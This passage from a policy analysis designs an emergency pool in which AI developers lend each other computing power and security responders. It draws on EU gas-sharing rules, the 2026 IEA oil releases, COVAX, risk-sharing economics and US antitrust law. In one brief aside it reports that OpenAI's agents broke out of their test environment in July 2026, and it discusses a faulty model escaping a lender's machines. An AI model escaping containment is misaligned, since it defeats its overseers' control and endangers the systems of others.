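Neighbouring countries were supposed to settle the details in bilateral agreements by December 2018. The European Court of Auditors' *Security of the supply of gas in the EU* (2024) reports that they needed about 40 and had concluded none by the deadline. In May 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened legal proceedings against 25 governments, but by January 2024 there were only eight agreements. The Commission's *solidarity and certain aspects concerning gas storage* (2025) counts nine.

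The Commission blamed technical complexity, a lack of expertise in national administrations and difficulty in agreeing on fair compensation. The price of gas is easy to look up, but a factory that loses gas worth 900 might lose production worth 5,000, and a government that expects to be the borrower has good reason to keep the lost production out of the bill. Governments could also put off settling compensation because they had a duty to help even without an agreement. Without one, they were to agree on ad hoc measures, which meant negotiating over money during the emergency.

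### Default terms for sharing gas

After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the EU adopted temporary default terms for countries that had no bilateral agreement. The Commission tested them with 11 governments that December and found that compensation was still complicated. The EU made default terms permanent in a 2024 law. They have applied since January 2025, according to EUR-Lex's *Gas supply security in the EU*, and remain in force in 2026. The nine existing agreements take precedence between the countries that signed them. Other governments now only have to make their "best endeavours" to reach an agreement.

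Under the default terms, compensation may not exceed "reasonable costs", though the law gives no figure. Unless the two governments agree otherwise, compensation covers the gas, storage and transport, the helper's legal costs, and indirect costs such as damages for customers who were cut off. The price of the gas is the helper's day-ahead market price (the price for delivery the next day) on the day before the request.

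This price is close to the crisis price, but bidding that starts after the request can't raise it. Suppose the price of computing power has climbed from 3 to 7 when A asks for help, and later reaches 9. Under the gas rule, A would pay B 700 for its 100 unit-days, which is 200 less than they would cost at the later market price. If the price fell back to 5 instead, A would pay 200 more than at the later market price. Both sides bear some risk, but neither can gain by stalling.

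A country must request gas at least 48 hours before it needs it. Its neighbours have 18 hours to answer, and the country then has six hours to confirm how much it will take, which leaves 24 hours to arrange delivery. A neighbour may refuse only if it lacks enough gas for its own protected customers or enough pipeline capacity, and it may withhold only the affected volumes.

The borrower pays first, and the regulators of both countries check the bill within three months of the end of the emergency. If they disagree, ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, works out the indirect costs and gives an opinion within another three months. It can take up to two months longer if it needs more information. The borrower may then get some money back or owe more. If a later court case adds significant new costs, the regulators check the bill again.

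The European Commission reports that no country asked for help in 2024. In an exercise that November, voluntary offers of gas lowered the overall cost, but participants still needed clearer procedures and contracts. A real emergency could therefore expose problems, especially over what counts as reasonable. Still, the default terms gave every pair of neighbours a price formula, which six years of negotiation had not done.

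### Lost income and interrupted customers

An AI pool could also use a price that nobody can influence once the emergency starts. Computing power has no single public market like the one for gas, so the administrator could publish a monthly price for each type of chip, based on what several cloud companies charge to rent it. The price for a loan would be the average over the 90 days before the trigger, which would keep it close to 3 in the example.

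A flat price gives B a reason to keep its losses from the loan small. If B gets 3 for every unit-day, it keeps the difference between that payment and its losses, so it has a reason to lend idle machines first and interrupt its best customers last. If A instead repaid B's losses, B wouldn't care how large they were. A flat price also avoids arguments over how much B loses when it interrupts its own research. B might say that a week's delay to its next model cost it millions, and nobody could prove or disprove it.

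The flat price already covers B's lost sales, so B must not claim those again. The standing fees have already paid for keeping the reserve ready, so B should not charge for that either, although gas suppliers are sometimes allowed to.

B may also owe credits to its own customers, because business contracts often promise that a service will be available for a certain share of each month. B could limit what it owes by setting a fixed credit in its contracts for each hour lost to a pool emergency. It could also ask customers how much they would accept to be interrupted, and interrupt those who ask for the least first. Suppose customers with work that can wait would give up 60 unit-days for 0.5 each, and the other 40 would cost 2 each. The credits would come to 110, compared with 200 if B paid everyone the higher rate.

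A should repay these credits, but the amount needs a limit. Governments can probably accept the EU's rule that a court case may reopen the bill, but a small company could owe more than the loss it avoided. The pool could accept only claims that B reports within six months, and cap them at the price of the loan. A would then owe at most 600 for its 100 unit-days, and B would cover anything above that.

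Developers don't normally sell their security staff's time, so it has no market price. The members could agree on a daily rate each year that covers pay, travel and the work left undone at the responders' own company, using the rates of commercial response firms as a check. At $3,000 per person per day, a team of four would cost $120,000 for ten days. If B has to hire outsiders to protect its own systems while its team is away, it could add that cost to the bill, up to an agreed limit.

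### Damage caused by helpers

A responder working quickly on unfamiliar systems may delete evidence of an intrusion or shut down a working service. Suppose B's team saves A 70 on average and B charges only its costs of 10. The team also has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake that costs A 100, which is an average loss of 5. A still gains 55 on average if it bears that loss itself. B only breaks even, so if it had to pay for mistakes, it would lose 5 on average by helping and would either refuse or charge more.

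A should therefore bear the cost of ordinary mistakes. B should still pay for deliberate harm and gross negligence, meaning carelessness far below professional standards, because otherwise it could send untrained people at no risk to itself. The EU's gas rules divide the EU's own liability in a similar way, since the country that receives the gas doesn't pay for unlawful conduct. Members could also jointly insure against the cost of ordinary mistakes, so that one bad mistake doesn't ruin a small borrower.

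Lenders of computing power face the opposite danger. If A runs a faulty model on B's machines, the model might damage B's systems or break out of them, as OpenAI's agents did from their test environment in July 2026. A should pay for any resulting damage unless B failed to isolate the machines as agreed. These clauses would only settle which company pays in the end, and an outsider such as Hugging Face could still sue either one.

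### Paying while a dispute runs

The gas rules require prompt payment but set no deadline. A pool could require the lender to bill weekly and the borrower to pay within 30 days. A dispute over the bill must not interrupt the help. GAO noted that even a six-month arbitration need not have disrupted oil sharing, provided the oil moved in the meantime.

The lender also needs money while a bill is in dispute. Suppose B bills A for 480, with 300 for the machines and 180 for customers' claims, and A disputes the whole 180. The agreement could require A to pay the 300 plus half of the disputed amount, or 390 in total, within the 30 days. An arbitrator would then have 90 days to decide. If the arbitrator allows 120 of the customers' claims, A owes another 30, and if the arbitrator allows only 50, B returns 40.

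Whoever owes the difference should also pay interest, at a rate higher than the companies normally pay to borrow. Otherwise A could dispute every bill to get a cheap loan from B.

Arbitrators who tend to split the difference encourage both sides to exaggerate. The members could instead require the arbitrator to choose one side's figure without changing it. If B's customers lost 120 but B claims 300, the arbitrator will probably choose A's offer of 100.

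## Keeping members to the agreement when it costs them

An arbitrator can settle B's bill only if B has sent the machines. B may be tempted to keep them, because it may be able to earn far more by selling its computing time at the crisis price, and it may gain A's customers if A fails. Both temptations grow as the emergency gets worse, so B gives up more by honouring the agreement as A's need increases.

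### Risk sharing without a court

Economists have studied this problem in poor villages, where households help one another through bad harvests without written contracts. *Reciprocity without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion, 1993) models two households whose incomes vary from year to year. In any year, the household that has done better can give to the other. No court forces it to, but if it refuses, it will get no help in its own bad years. That is enough to sustain small gifts. But if one household has lost nearly everything, full sharing would require a large gift, and the other will give only as much as the future help it expects is worth to it. This limit is lowest when both have a bad year, because giving up grain is hardest for a household that has little.

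In Narayana Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996), the terms can depend on what has happened before. Under the best arrangement in the model, a household that is tempted to refuse to help gets better terms, just good enough to keep it in the agreement. It keeps them until the other household is tempted to refuse, so its help is partly repaid later. A and B could similarly promise C lower standing fees in later years if it lends during an emergency that makes lending unusually expensive.

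Unlike these households, AI developers can sign contracts and sue, which makes refusing to help riskier, but they also compete, so a company may gain from the failure of one it has promised to help.

### The compliance condition

Suppose C would gain 40 by refusing to lend, but the others would then expel it. Membership is worth 5 a year to C on average, after fees. (All figures for the three companies are again illustrative.) A benefit that arrives next year is worth less than one today, which economists express with a *discount factor*. If the yearly factor is 0.9, next year's 5 is worth 4.5 today, the following year's is worth 4.05, and all future years together, continuing indefinitely, are worth 45. C therefore lends, because staying a member is worth more than the 40 it would gain by refusing.

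Suppose C thinks the arrangement has only a 50% chance of continuing each year. Next year's 5 is worth 2.25 today, the following year's about 1, and the whole series about 4. C would be about 36 better off refusing. To change C's mind, the others would need to hold a deposit of about 36 that C loses if it refuses.

In general, a member complies if

*g* ≤ *D* + *b* · δ*s* / (1 − δ*s*)

where *g* is its gain from refusing, *D* is its deposit, *b* is the yearly benefit of membership, δ is the discount factor and *s* is the chance each year that the arrangement continues.

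| Chance each year that the arrangement continues | Value today of future benefits | Deposit needed if refusing gains 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45.0 | 0 |
| 95% | 29.5 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 21.3 | 18.7 |
| 75% | 10.4 | 29.6 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 35.9 |

The margin in the first row is smaller than it looks, because C does better by refusing if it thinks the pool has even a 1.3 per cent chance of collapsing each year.

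The condition is also another reason to repay helpers. In the earlier example where C had only a 10 per cent chance of an emergency, free mutual help was worth nothing to C on balance and refusing would save it 10, so it would refuse every time. If borrowers repay their helpers' costs, C saves nothing by refusing, and membership is worth 7 a year to it.

An agreement with a fixed end date is weaker than one without. In the last year, members have no future benefits to lose, so everyone expects some to refuse to share. That makes membership less valuable in the year before, so refusals become more likely then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Members can avoid this by extending a five-year agreement by one year every year, so that the end is always five years away.

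### A company that expects to win

A frontier developer may believe that it will soon have a *decisive lead*, an advantage so large that its rivals can no longer catch up, perhaps because its models are beginning to do most of its research. If it sees an even chance that it won't need its rivals' chips or investigators by next year, next year's benefits are worth half as much to it. It may then behave like the member that sees only an even chance of the arrangement continuing, even if it trusts the other members completely. A company that expects a rival to win is in much the same position, because it may not survive long enough to be helped.

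The gain from refusing is probably larger too. A developer close to a decisive lead could lose it by interrupting a training run for a month, and might value that month at far more than 40.

Other members can't see what a company privately expects. Its public forecasts are little help, since it has reasons to sound confident to investors whatever it believes. Doubts about one member can also lead others to refuse. If B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that C will leave and end the pool, B's expected future benefits fall from 45 to about 21, so B will also refuse when refusing gains it 40.

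### COVAX

COVAX tested an agreed allocation rule under severe pressure. The WHO and two international vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020. It planned to distribute doses in proportion to population until each participating country could vaccinate a fifth of its people, and it aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

Rich countries had meanwhile signed their own contracts. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the medical journal BMJ that buyers had reserved about 7.5 billion doses by mid-November 2020. Some 51 per cent of these were for high-income countries, which had 14 per cent of the world's population. COVAX was still raising money then, so its orders came after many of theirs. It also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back vaccine exports, and COVAX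 received almost nothing more from the institute until November.

COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it shipped its billionth in mid-January 2022. It had delivered nearly two billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023, but by then many countries no longer wanted more. Rich countries donated many doses in the second half of 2021, but some arrived close to expiry. According to UNICEF, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly for that reason.

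Hardly anyone had to break the allocation rule for this to happen, because the rule covered only the doses that reached COVAX. Governments could keep doses away from COVAX without breaking a promise. The condition above helps explain why they did. A rich government with several contracts of its own expected little future help from COVAX, and any government that exported vaccine during a wave of deaths at home would have suffered serious political damage.

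B could leave a pool short of compute in the same way, by promising all its chips to customers under contracts that don't allow interruptions. When A asked for help, B could truthfully say it had no chips to lend. The agreement should therefore require each member to include the pool's right to interrupt in enough of its customer contracts to cover its whole reserve.

### Delivery of the 2026 oil pledges

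The governments that agreed to release emergency oil in March 2026 had stronger reasons to comply, because they had worked together in the IEA for decades and expected to need one another again. Governments that delivered late faced no penalty.

| Date | Released so far (million barrels) | Share of the 426 million pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2026 | 325 | 76% |
| 15 October 2026 | 330 | 77% |
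| 6 November 2026 | 349 | 82% |
| End of February 2027 (planned) | 420 | 99% |

The October figures come from The Straits Times' *325 million barrels of oil from strategic reserves released* and The Business Times' *IEA to speed up release of oil stocks* (2026). The later figures come from the IEA's November report, as relayed by Boursorama. The National reported that the total was still about 325 million barrels on 7 October.

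The totals don't show how widely members differed. By mid-October, some had released more than they promised, but Spain had released only 3.7 million of its 11.5 million barrels, The Business Times reports. A government that releases its oil late loses little, because the oil others release lowers the price for every buyer, including those in countries that have released nothing.

### The diesel export dispute

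By the end of September the shortage was mainly of diesel. *US tells France and Germany to release diesel stocks* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration told the two countries to draw down their emergency diesel or face a possible ban on American diesel exports. American officials believed that France and Germany had not fully delivered what they promised in March. European governments were reluctant because they might need the diesel themselves if the war dragged on. B might give the same reason for keeping its responders at home.

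The United States was late delivering its own share of the oil while it was threatening others over late delivery. It originally planned to deliver its 172 million barrels in about 120 days, but in November the IEA expected another 37 million barrels from the American reserve by the end of February. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that America had done its part by releasing the 172 million barrels, but The National described that release as still in progress a week later.

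On 2 October, G7 leaders reaffirmed a commitment not to restrict energy exports to one another. They also promised to release 100 million barrels over four months, with a substantial amount of diesel in the first 20 days, and asked the IEA to monitor delivery (Prime Minister of Canada, *G7 Leaders’ statement on global energy security and market stability*, 2026). Trump ruled out an export ban the same day, saying it "was never really on the table" (CNA, *Trump rules out diesel export ban after European release*, 2026).

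The threat appears to have worked, but it produced little new oil. JPMorgan's analysts thought governments already owed most of the 100 million barrels, and Germany's economy ministry mentioned only the volume set in March, according to Geo News (2026). One of Reuters' sources said Washington had asked the EU for 120 million barrels of diesel over six months. At the end of October, eleven EU countries promised 20.5 million by the end of January. The threat probably got the Americans some diesel sooner, though record prices were also pushing European governments to release it.

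Both sides also came to trust each other less. Hours before the G7 announcement, a European Commission spokesperson said that a ban would "undermine our trust in the United States as a reliable partner", according to Xinhua's *EU welcomes G7 no-ban decision, says export curbs would damage trust* (2026). In November Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, asked whether America needed a diesel reserve if it couldn't count on the Europeans to act with it. Oil Review's *США розглядають збільшення експорту дизпального до Європи* (2026), a Ukrainian report, took this from an interview in The Wall Street Journal. In the compliance condition, this loss of trust is a fall in *s*, so a threat can bring one delivery forward and still make the next refusal more likely.

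Kpler, a data company, had expected that political pressure would fade after the American elections on 3 November and that some of the promised barrels would never arrive. Al Bayan points out that the schedules the IEA published ten days after the vote showed releases speeding up instead. Those schedules are only plans, and nobody will know until March whether governments kept to them.

### Deposits

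A deposit works even on a company that expects no further benefit from the pool. Each member would place money with a bank. If an arbitrator found that a member had refused a valid request, the arbitrator would order the bank to pay out that member's deposit. The money should go to the company that was left without help, because if the members shared it, they would gain by accusing one another.

Deposits are expensive, however. If money held by the bank earns 6 percentage points less than C could earn elsewhere, a deposit of 36 costs C about 2.2 a year, nearly half of what membership is worth to it. A bank's letter of credit, which pays out on the arbitrator's order, would be cheaper for a company with good credit. A small developer might not be able to afford either.

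The right to sue reduces the deposit that members need. Suppose C's refusal costs A 90, and A has an even chance of winning that amount in court after three years. C's expected loss from a lawsuit is then worth about 33 today. C also loses 4 in future benefits, so refusing costs it 37 in total and a deposit of 3 would be enough. But commercial contracts often cap damages well below the real loss, and a cap of 20 would raise the necessary deposit to about 29.

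The arbitrator also has to distinguish a company that refuses to help from one that is unable to. The agreement should list the acceptable excuses, such as an emergency of the lender's own or a failure at the site that holds its reserve, and an outsider should be able to check each one. A government order not to lend is harder to classify, because accepting it as an excuse gives a reluctant lender a reason to ask for such an order.

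No affordable deposit will keep a company to the agreement if it values a decisive lead at 1,000. But asking for a deposit may still help members judge whether a company intends to comply. A company that expects to comply also expects to get its money back, so the others have reason to doubt its intentions if it is rich and still resists paying.

### Reserves in someone else's hands

If a third party holds the resource, no member has to decide whether to lend it. The ICG's vaccine stockpiles work like this. By the time an outbreak starts, the manufacturer has already made the doses, and the ICG's four member agencies can send them without asking any government to give up its own.

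The members could jointly rent 100 units of computing power from a cloud company and sublet them to customers who accept interruption. In an emergency, the pool's administrator would reassign the machines, and C couldn't prevent this, however much it would gain by doing so. This is the only remedy that works equally well whatever C expects to happen next year.

The cloud company could demand a higher price in an emergency unless its contract fixed the price in advance. Many large cloud companies also own stakes in AI developers or build models themselves, so a neutral one may be hard to find. The government of the country where the machines are located can also block their use, much as India's government held back vaccine that COVAX had already ordered.

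Holding people in reserve is harder. A separate response firm could employ a few teams, but they would not know the members' systems as well as the members' own engineers do. The members might pay the firm for enough responders to cover the first days of an emergency and rely on one another for the rest.

### Losing rights

The other members may not carry out a threat to expel C, because C supplies 60 of the pool's 100 units and A and B would soon want it back. A threat of suspension is more believable but much weaker. Losing benefits of 5 a year for three years would cost C about 12 in today's money, and a suspension would have to last 21 years to outweigh a gain of 40 from breaking the agreement.

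The IEA's formula for supply rights needs no such vote, because it assumes every country has met its duties to save oil and hold stocks. A country that has neglected either duty gets no extra oil to cover the shortfall.

The pool could calculate claims in the same way. Suppose B has promised to keep 30 units in reserve but can free only 10 when an emergency requires 50. If B had kept its promise, it would have needed 20 units from the others, so the pool sends only 20. B then has 30 units and is 20 short, the same amount it failed to keep in reserve. If the pool covered B's whole shortfall, it would send 40, and A and C would also have to supply the 20 units B failed to reserve.

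Nobody has to accuse B or agree on a punishment, which matters in a group of three because the other two members are B's competitors. The administrator can use the number in the agreement without an accurate count of what B has.

This calculation affects only a member that needs help. If B has neglected its reserve and the emergency hits A, A goes short. The members could partly correct this by counting help C withheld as help C has already received. If C owed A 20 units and supplied only 5, the administrator would take 15 off C's next claim. But this would not deter a company that never expects to make another claim.

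### Publicity

In the oil case, governments relied mainly on publicity and peer pressure. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, wrote to member governments before the agency's board met on 15 October, asking those with outstanding commitments to speed up, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*. On the day of the meeting, Spain announced it would release another 4.4 million barrels that month, more than it had released in the previous seven months combined. The timing suggests the pressure helped, although Spain may have planned the release anyway.

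The eleven EU countries that promised diesel asked the European Commission to collect monthly figures on which products each had released, how much and when. Energy ministers are to review progress on 10 December, according to LB.ua's *Euronews* (2026).

Publicity takes little effort, but it works only if everyone agrees on what a member promised. In October nobody could say for certain how much oil was overdue. Measured against the 400 million barrels in the March announcement, 75 million were outstanding. The IEA spoke of about 100 million, which fits the 426 million that governments had pledged. The G7 did not say whether its own 100 million included any of this. The pledges also did not fix the mix of fuels. The IEA's March list contained 301 million barrels of crude and 125 million of refined products, but governments could still change the split, according to Rigzone's *IEA Oil Release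 Set to Exceed Agreed Volume*. Washington could complain that France and Germany had released too little diesel, but it couldn't point to an agreed amount that they had missed.

A developer that refused to help contain a rival's dangerous model might lose customers and staff if the public found out. If C expected to lose 10 this way, the necessary deposit would fall from 36 to 26. A bad reputation may hurt companies that sell to other businesses more than it hurts governments, because the companies' customers can leave. But C could probably give an explanation that few outsiders could check, so the arbitrator should publish a short finding on every refusal.

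### Government orders

A government can compel a company to help even if the company no longer cares about staying in the pool. The EU's gas rules rely on such orders, because a country that helps another cuts off gas to its own industrial customers. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill certain orders ahead of others. If a law backed the pool, C would risk fines or heavier penalties by refusing, and the members could keep their deposits small.

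Governments can use the same powers to stop help from leaving the country. India's government did this with vaccine in 2021, and the American government threatened to do it with diesel. Google DeepMind is based in London, and American developers run data centres in many countries, so even a pool of the best-known companies would cross borders. Its members would want their governments to promise in advance not to block loans between members, as the G7 leaders promised for energy. The G7 promise carries no penalty either, and the American government was considering a ban on diesel exports only days before reaffirming it.

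### Whether such agreements survive a crisis

Sceptics think governments and companies will put themselves first in an emergency, whatever they have signed. Writing in Resources in the mid-1980s, Bohi and Toman complained that studies of joint oil reserves calculated the gains from a plan by assuming governments would carry it out. They thought the IEA's sharing scheme was unlikely to move oil anywhere the market would not have sent it, and dismissed other parts of the system as "vague exhortations". Later events give them some support. IEA members have never activated the sharing scheme, and COVAX fell far short in the year when vaccine mattered most.

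But Bohi and Toman judged that the larger importers were willing to cooperate if and only if they could be sure that enough others would. The United States held most of the government-owned oil, so a country that undermined the joint effort risked losing the benefit of American stocks, which was worth more to it than the benefit of its own stocks. They also saw the IEA's regular meetings as a way for governments to reassure one another.

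They proposed letting each country contribute in the way it minded least. The United States would sell oil from its reserve, and the others, which disliked using their stocks early, would commit to cutting demand. This lowers *g* in the compliance condition instead of raising the penalty. In an AI pool, C could lend mostly chips and A, which has few, could lend an evaluator, so both would have less reason to refuse.

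The 2026 oil release is fairly good evidence that shared interest can keep members to an agreement. Governments delivered three-quarters of what they had pledged in under seven months, although no rule punished those that fell behind. Every member wanted lower prices, whereas Sweden had no such shared interest to rely on in 1979.

Automatic penalties have been tested less. The IEA's method of calculating supply rights has never been used in a real emergency. It gives members a reason to comply if they expect to need help, as most developers probably do for now, but not if they believe they are about to win. To guard against that, a pool would need to keep some of its reserve where no member can withhold it. If a third party held 40 of the 100 units, A could still receive its full claim of 40 even if B and C both refused.

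## Staying within competition law and protecting secrets

Deposits and jointly held reserves make C more likely to help A, but they also tie competitors more closely together, which can be illegal. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A court might object to several features of the pool in the running example. Each company keeps 10 per cent of its capacity interruptible, so it has less to sell to customers who need uninterrupted service. The three companies fix a price for emergency loans, and that price could become a floor for their ordinary prices. Each also learns how much computing power the others have and when they need more, which helps it predict their products.

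### Lending machines and slowing down

American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to an output restriction if they have little experience of that kind of arrangement.

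A promise to lend A 30 units in an emergency would probably come under the rule of reason, because it gives A capacity it would otherwise lack and interrupts B's and C's work only temporarily, as a side effect. Felstead counts shared computing power for safety work among the useful forms of collaboration.

A promise by all three to stop training when one of their models proves dangerous is much riskier, because it restricts output directly. Felstead assesses four versions of such a pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

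| How developers come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause | Considerable, and probably *per se* |
| Each promises a shared auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | High, though independent, objective tests would help their defence |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

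The wording of an agreement matters too. Holland & Knight advise that a court will view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

The rule suggested earlier, that a borrower must pause its optional training before it claims other members' machines, comes close to breaking competition law. A could avoid the pause by not borrowing, but a plaintiff might still call the rule an agreement to restrict output. It would be safer to require A to use its own reserve first and let it choose which work to stop. The companies should also keep any agreement on the pace of development in a separate document, so that a court could strike down that agreement without ending the pool.

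### The oil companies' defence

The IEA's sharing system relied on oil companies to redirect their cargoes, which exposed the American ones to antitrust suits. Congress gave them a limited defence in 1975. The U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements*, which contains the current text, requires a company sued under federal or state antitrust law to show that it was developing or carrying out an approved plan and that it followed the rules. The defence fails if the other side proves that the company's purpose was to injure competition. A company also has a defence for breaking a contract if its actions under the plan during an emergency were the main cause. B would want similar protection when it interrupts service to its customers.

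In return, the companies accept close supervision. A full-time federal employee must attend every meeting, and each meeting must have a full record, with a transcript where practical. The attorney general must approve each plan and can later revoke it, which ends the protection for anything the companies do afterwards.

A 1985 GAO report described how this worked in a 1983 test. Up to four government observers and a court reporter watched one or two American oil experts at daily meetings. The observers asked people to avoid side conversations, which they couldn't record, and the American experts had to log their unwritten exchanges with other companies. The industry group running the test complained that this discouraged quick, informal meetings. American officials replied that they had eased the rules with each test and that company lawyers had sometimes asked for the extra observers.

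The companies and the government also disagreed about which deals the defence should cover. It clearly covered deals that the IEA arranged, but companies wanted it to cover some ordinary deals they made on their own during an emergency. Without it, the IEA warned, companies might leave those deals for the agency to arrange, which would overload it. The government doubted that it could monitor so many transactions. GAO was also concerned that a company could abandon a customer, sell the oil to someone else at a higher price and then claim the contract defence. In the 1983 test, companies closed more than half of the supply gap through ordinary deals that had no protection. But this result rested on the assumption that they did so without talking to one another, so it shows little about a real emergency.

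These arguments helped delay a detailed plan that officials began drafting in 1979. The attorney general adopted it in 1988, according to the Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998). The law lapsed from the end of 1983 until 20 March 1984, and American companies stopped taking part in the IEA's work until Congress renewed it.

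The antitrust defence still exists, and Congress extended it in 1998 to cover help with coordinated releases of government stocks. Before then, according to the Department of Energy, the IEA could not ask American companies for their views on its plan for the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. The department's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2026) announced a two-day meeting of the industry's advisory board in June 2026, under the same law. For oil sharing, though, the defence applies only after the president finds that the treaty requires sharing, which has never happened.

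AI developers can't use a law written for oil companies, but they may not need an entirely new one. The oil companies made their first agreement in 1975 under the more general Defense Production Act. That act also provides a legal defence for approved voluntary agreements, and the U.S. Code's *Voluntary Agreements and Plans of Action For Preparedness Programs* (2023) limits that defence to the terms of a single subsection. A president might be able to use the act for a pool if AI emergencies threatened national defence.

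Whatever law they used, members would need approval well before an emergency. Oil companies must normally submit a plan 20 days before they use it, though officials can shorten this in a crisis. The draft triggers for the AI pool allow only two to four hours. Members would also need a rule for side deals, such as a loan beyond B's promised reserve. GAO described a workable rule for oil, under which companies that had already found a trading partner could submit their deal to the IEA's system for approval and so gain the protection.

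### The law in 2026

The nearest existing protection is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that it guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. If B and C helped A test a repair, the work might qualify, but lending A chips to retrain a commercial model might not count as research.

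On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan to slow development, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed in public to slow the improvement of their models, so that subscribers would pay the same monthly price for a worse product than competition would have produced. They concede in the complaint that no effect on products has appeared yet. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is on 23 December.

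Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. A pool that only lends machines therefore differs from what they object to. But they cite the safety cooperation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as evidence of an agreement, along with a working group that they say has met since July. Meetings about a pool could be cited in a similar complaint, so members should keep records of what they discuss.

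The White House Accord is not a legal defence for such meetings, even though the president signed it and the companies promised in it to hold them. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that it carries no legal weight. The accord could help to show that a meeting had a legitimate purpose, and the president's own Justice Department might hesitate to prosecute, but state attorneys general and private subscribers can still sue. GAO noted that even oil companies that separately agreed to government requests for help risked being treated as part of a conspiracy with the government at its centre.

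Federal regulators are not all sympathetic either. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others the day after the signing. The investigation concerns how the companies contain their agents and disclose incidents, not antitrust.

### Safe harbours and collusion

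Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Felstead proposes several *safe harbours*, rules that protect conduct meeting stated conditions. Congress could amend the research act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, if they are transparent, temporary and open to review. It could also copy the antitrust exemption it created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can already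 ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal, though a favourable answer would not stop a private lawsuit.

Any of these could also protect companies that collude. AI Central reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to keep competitors out through compliance costs. GAO warned that protecting more oil deals would make it harder for an injured company to prove bad intent, because the records companies filed to get protection would also be evidence of good intent.

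That is a strong reason to be wary of protecting agreements to slow down, since a cartel would want the same thing. It is a weaker objection to protecting emergency loans, which end within weeks and give a competitor more capacity. The pool's members should therefore ask for a safe harbour that covers only lending, and only after an independent finding that an emergency exists. They should also seek renewal at least a year before it expires, so that they don't lose protection during an emergency.

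### What a claim gives away

Even with legal protection, competitors can learn too much about each other. If every company must reserve 10 per cent of its capacity, anyone who knows that B reserves 30 units can work out that it has 300. If A asks for 40 units on one site for 20 days, its rivals can estimate the size of the model it is repairing. A request for responders reveals that A has a security problem, perhaps before its customers know. If B suddenly can't lend, rivals may suspect that it has an emergency of its own or an important training run under way.

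Even the bills reveal information about members' needs. In the earlier illustrative figures, B's share of the standing cost is $8.3 million, which is half of B's need minus a sixth of A's. B knows its own need is 20, so it can work out that A's is 10. If the administrator charged by bands, counting every need between 5 and 15 as 10, B would learn only that A's need falls in that range.

In the IEA's oil-sharing system, experts on loan from oil companies saw sensitive information while helping to match buyers with sellers. GAO worried that experts who saw prices might steer the best-paying buyers to their own employers. The IEA's rules forbade this and the experts did not make the final decision, but in May 1985 the companies decided that they would rather not supply prices. An AI pool should have an administrator whose staff do not work for any member. This table suggests what each party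 might see, with illustrative time limits.

| Information | What the administrator sees | What other members see | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and declared need | Exact figures | A range for each company | One year after newer figures replace it |
| Claim for computing power | Amount, chip type, duration and reason | The lender sees which machines to free, and when | 90 days after the final bill |
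| Incident report | The full report, shared only with the assessors | A same-day warning of any flaw they may share, without the company's name | 90 days after the assessors close the case |
| Model and data on borrowed machines | Nothing | Nothing | Before the machines go back |
| Decisions, awards and bills | Everything | A short summary after six months | After five years |

The last row has the longest limit because private plaintiffs generally have four years to bring a federal antitrust claim for damages, and members will need the records to defend themselves. During a lawsuit or investigation, members should not delete anything relevant to it. Government supervision creates another problem, since the public can inspect the oil companies' records, apart from trade secrets and a few other exceptions. Meeting minutes should therefore record that A qualified for 40 units and leave the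 details of its model in a separate file.

The administrator must also not pass one member's plans to another. If it told C that B was about to start a large training run, the two companies could coordinate without meeting.

With only three members, hiding names achieves little. If B has to free machines and has no emergency itself, the borrower must be A or C. Responders can't work anonymously in any case. They could promise to tell their own employer only what it needs to fix a shared flaw, and not to work on competing products for a few months. The work restriction should disrupt B little, because security staff rarely build products.

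### Keeping the pool open to smaller developers

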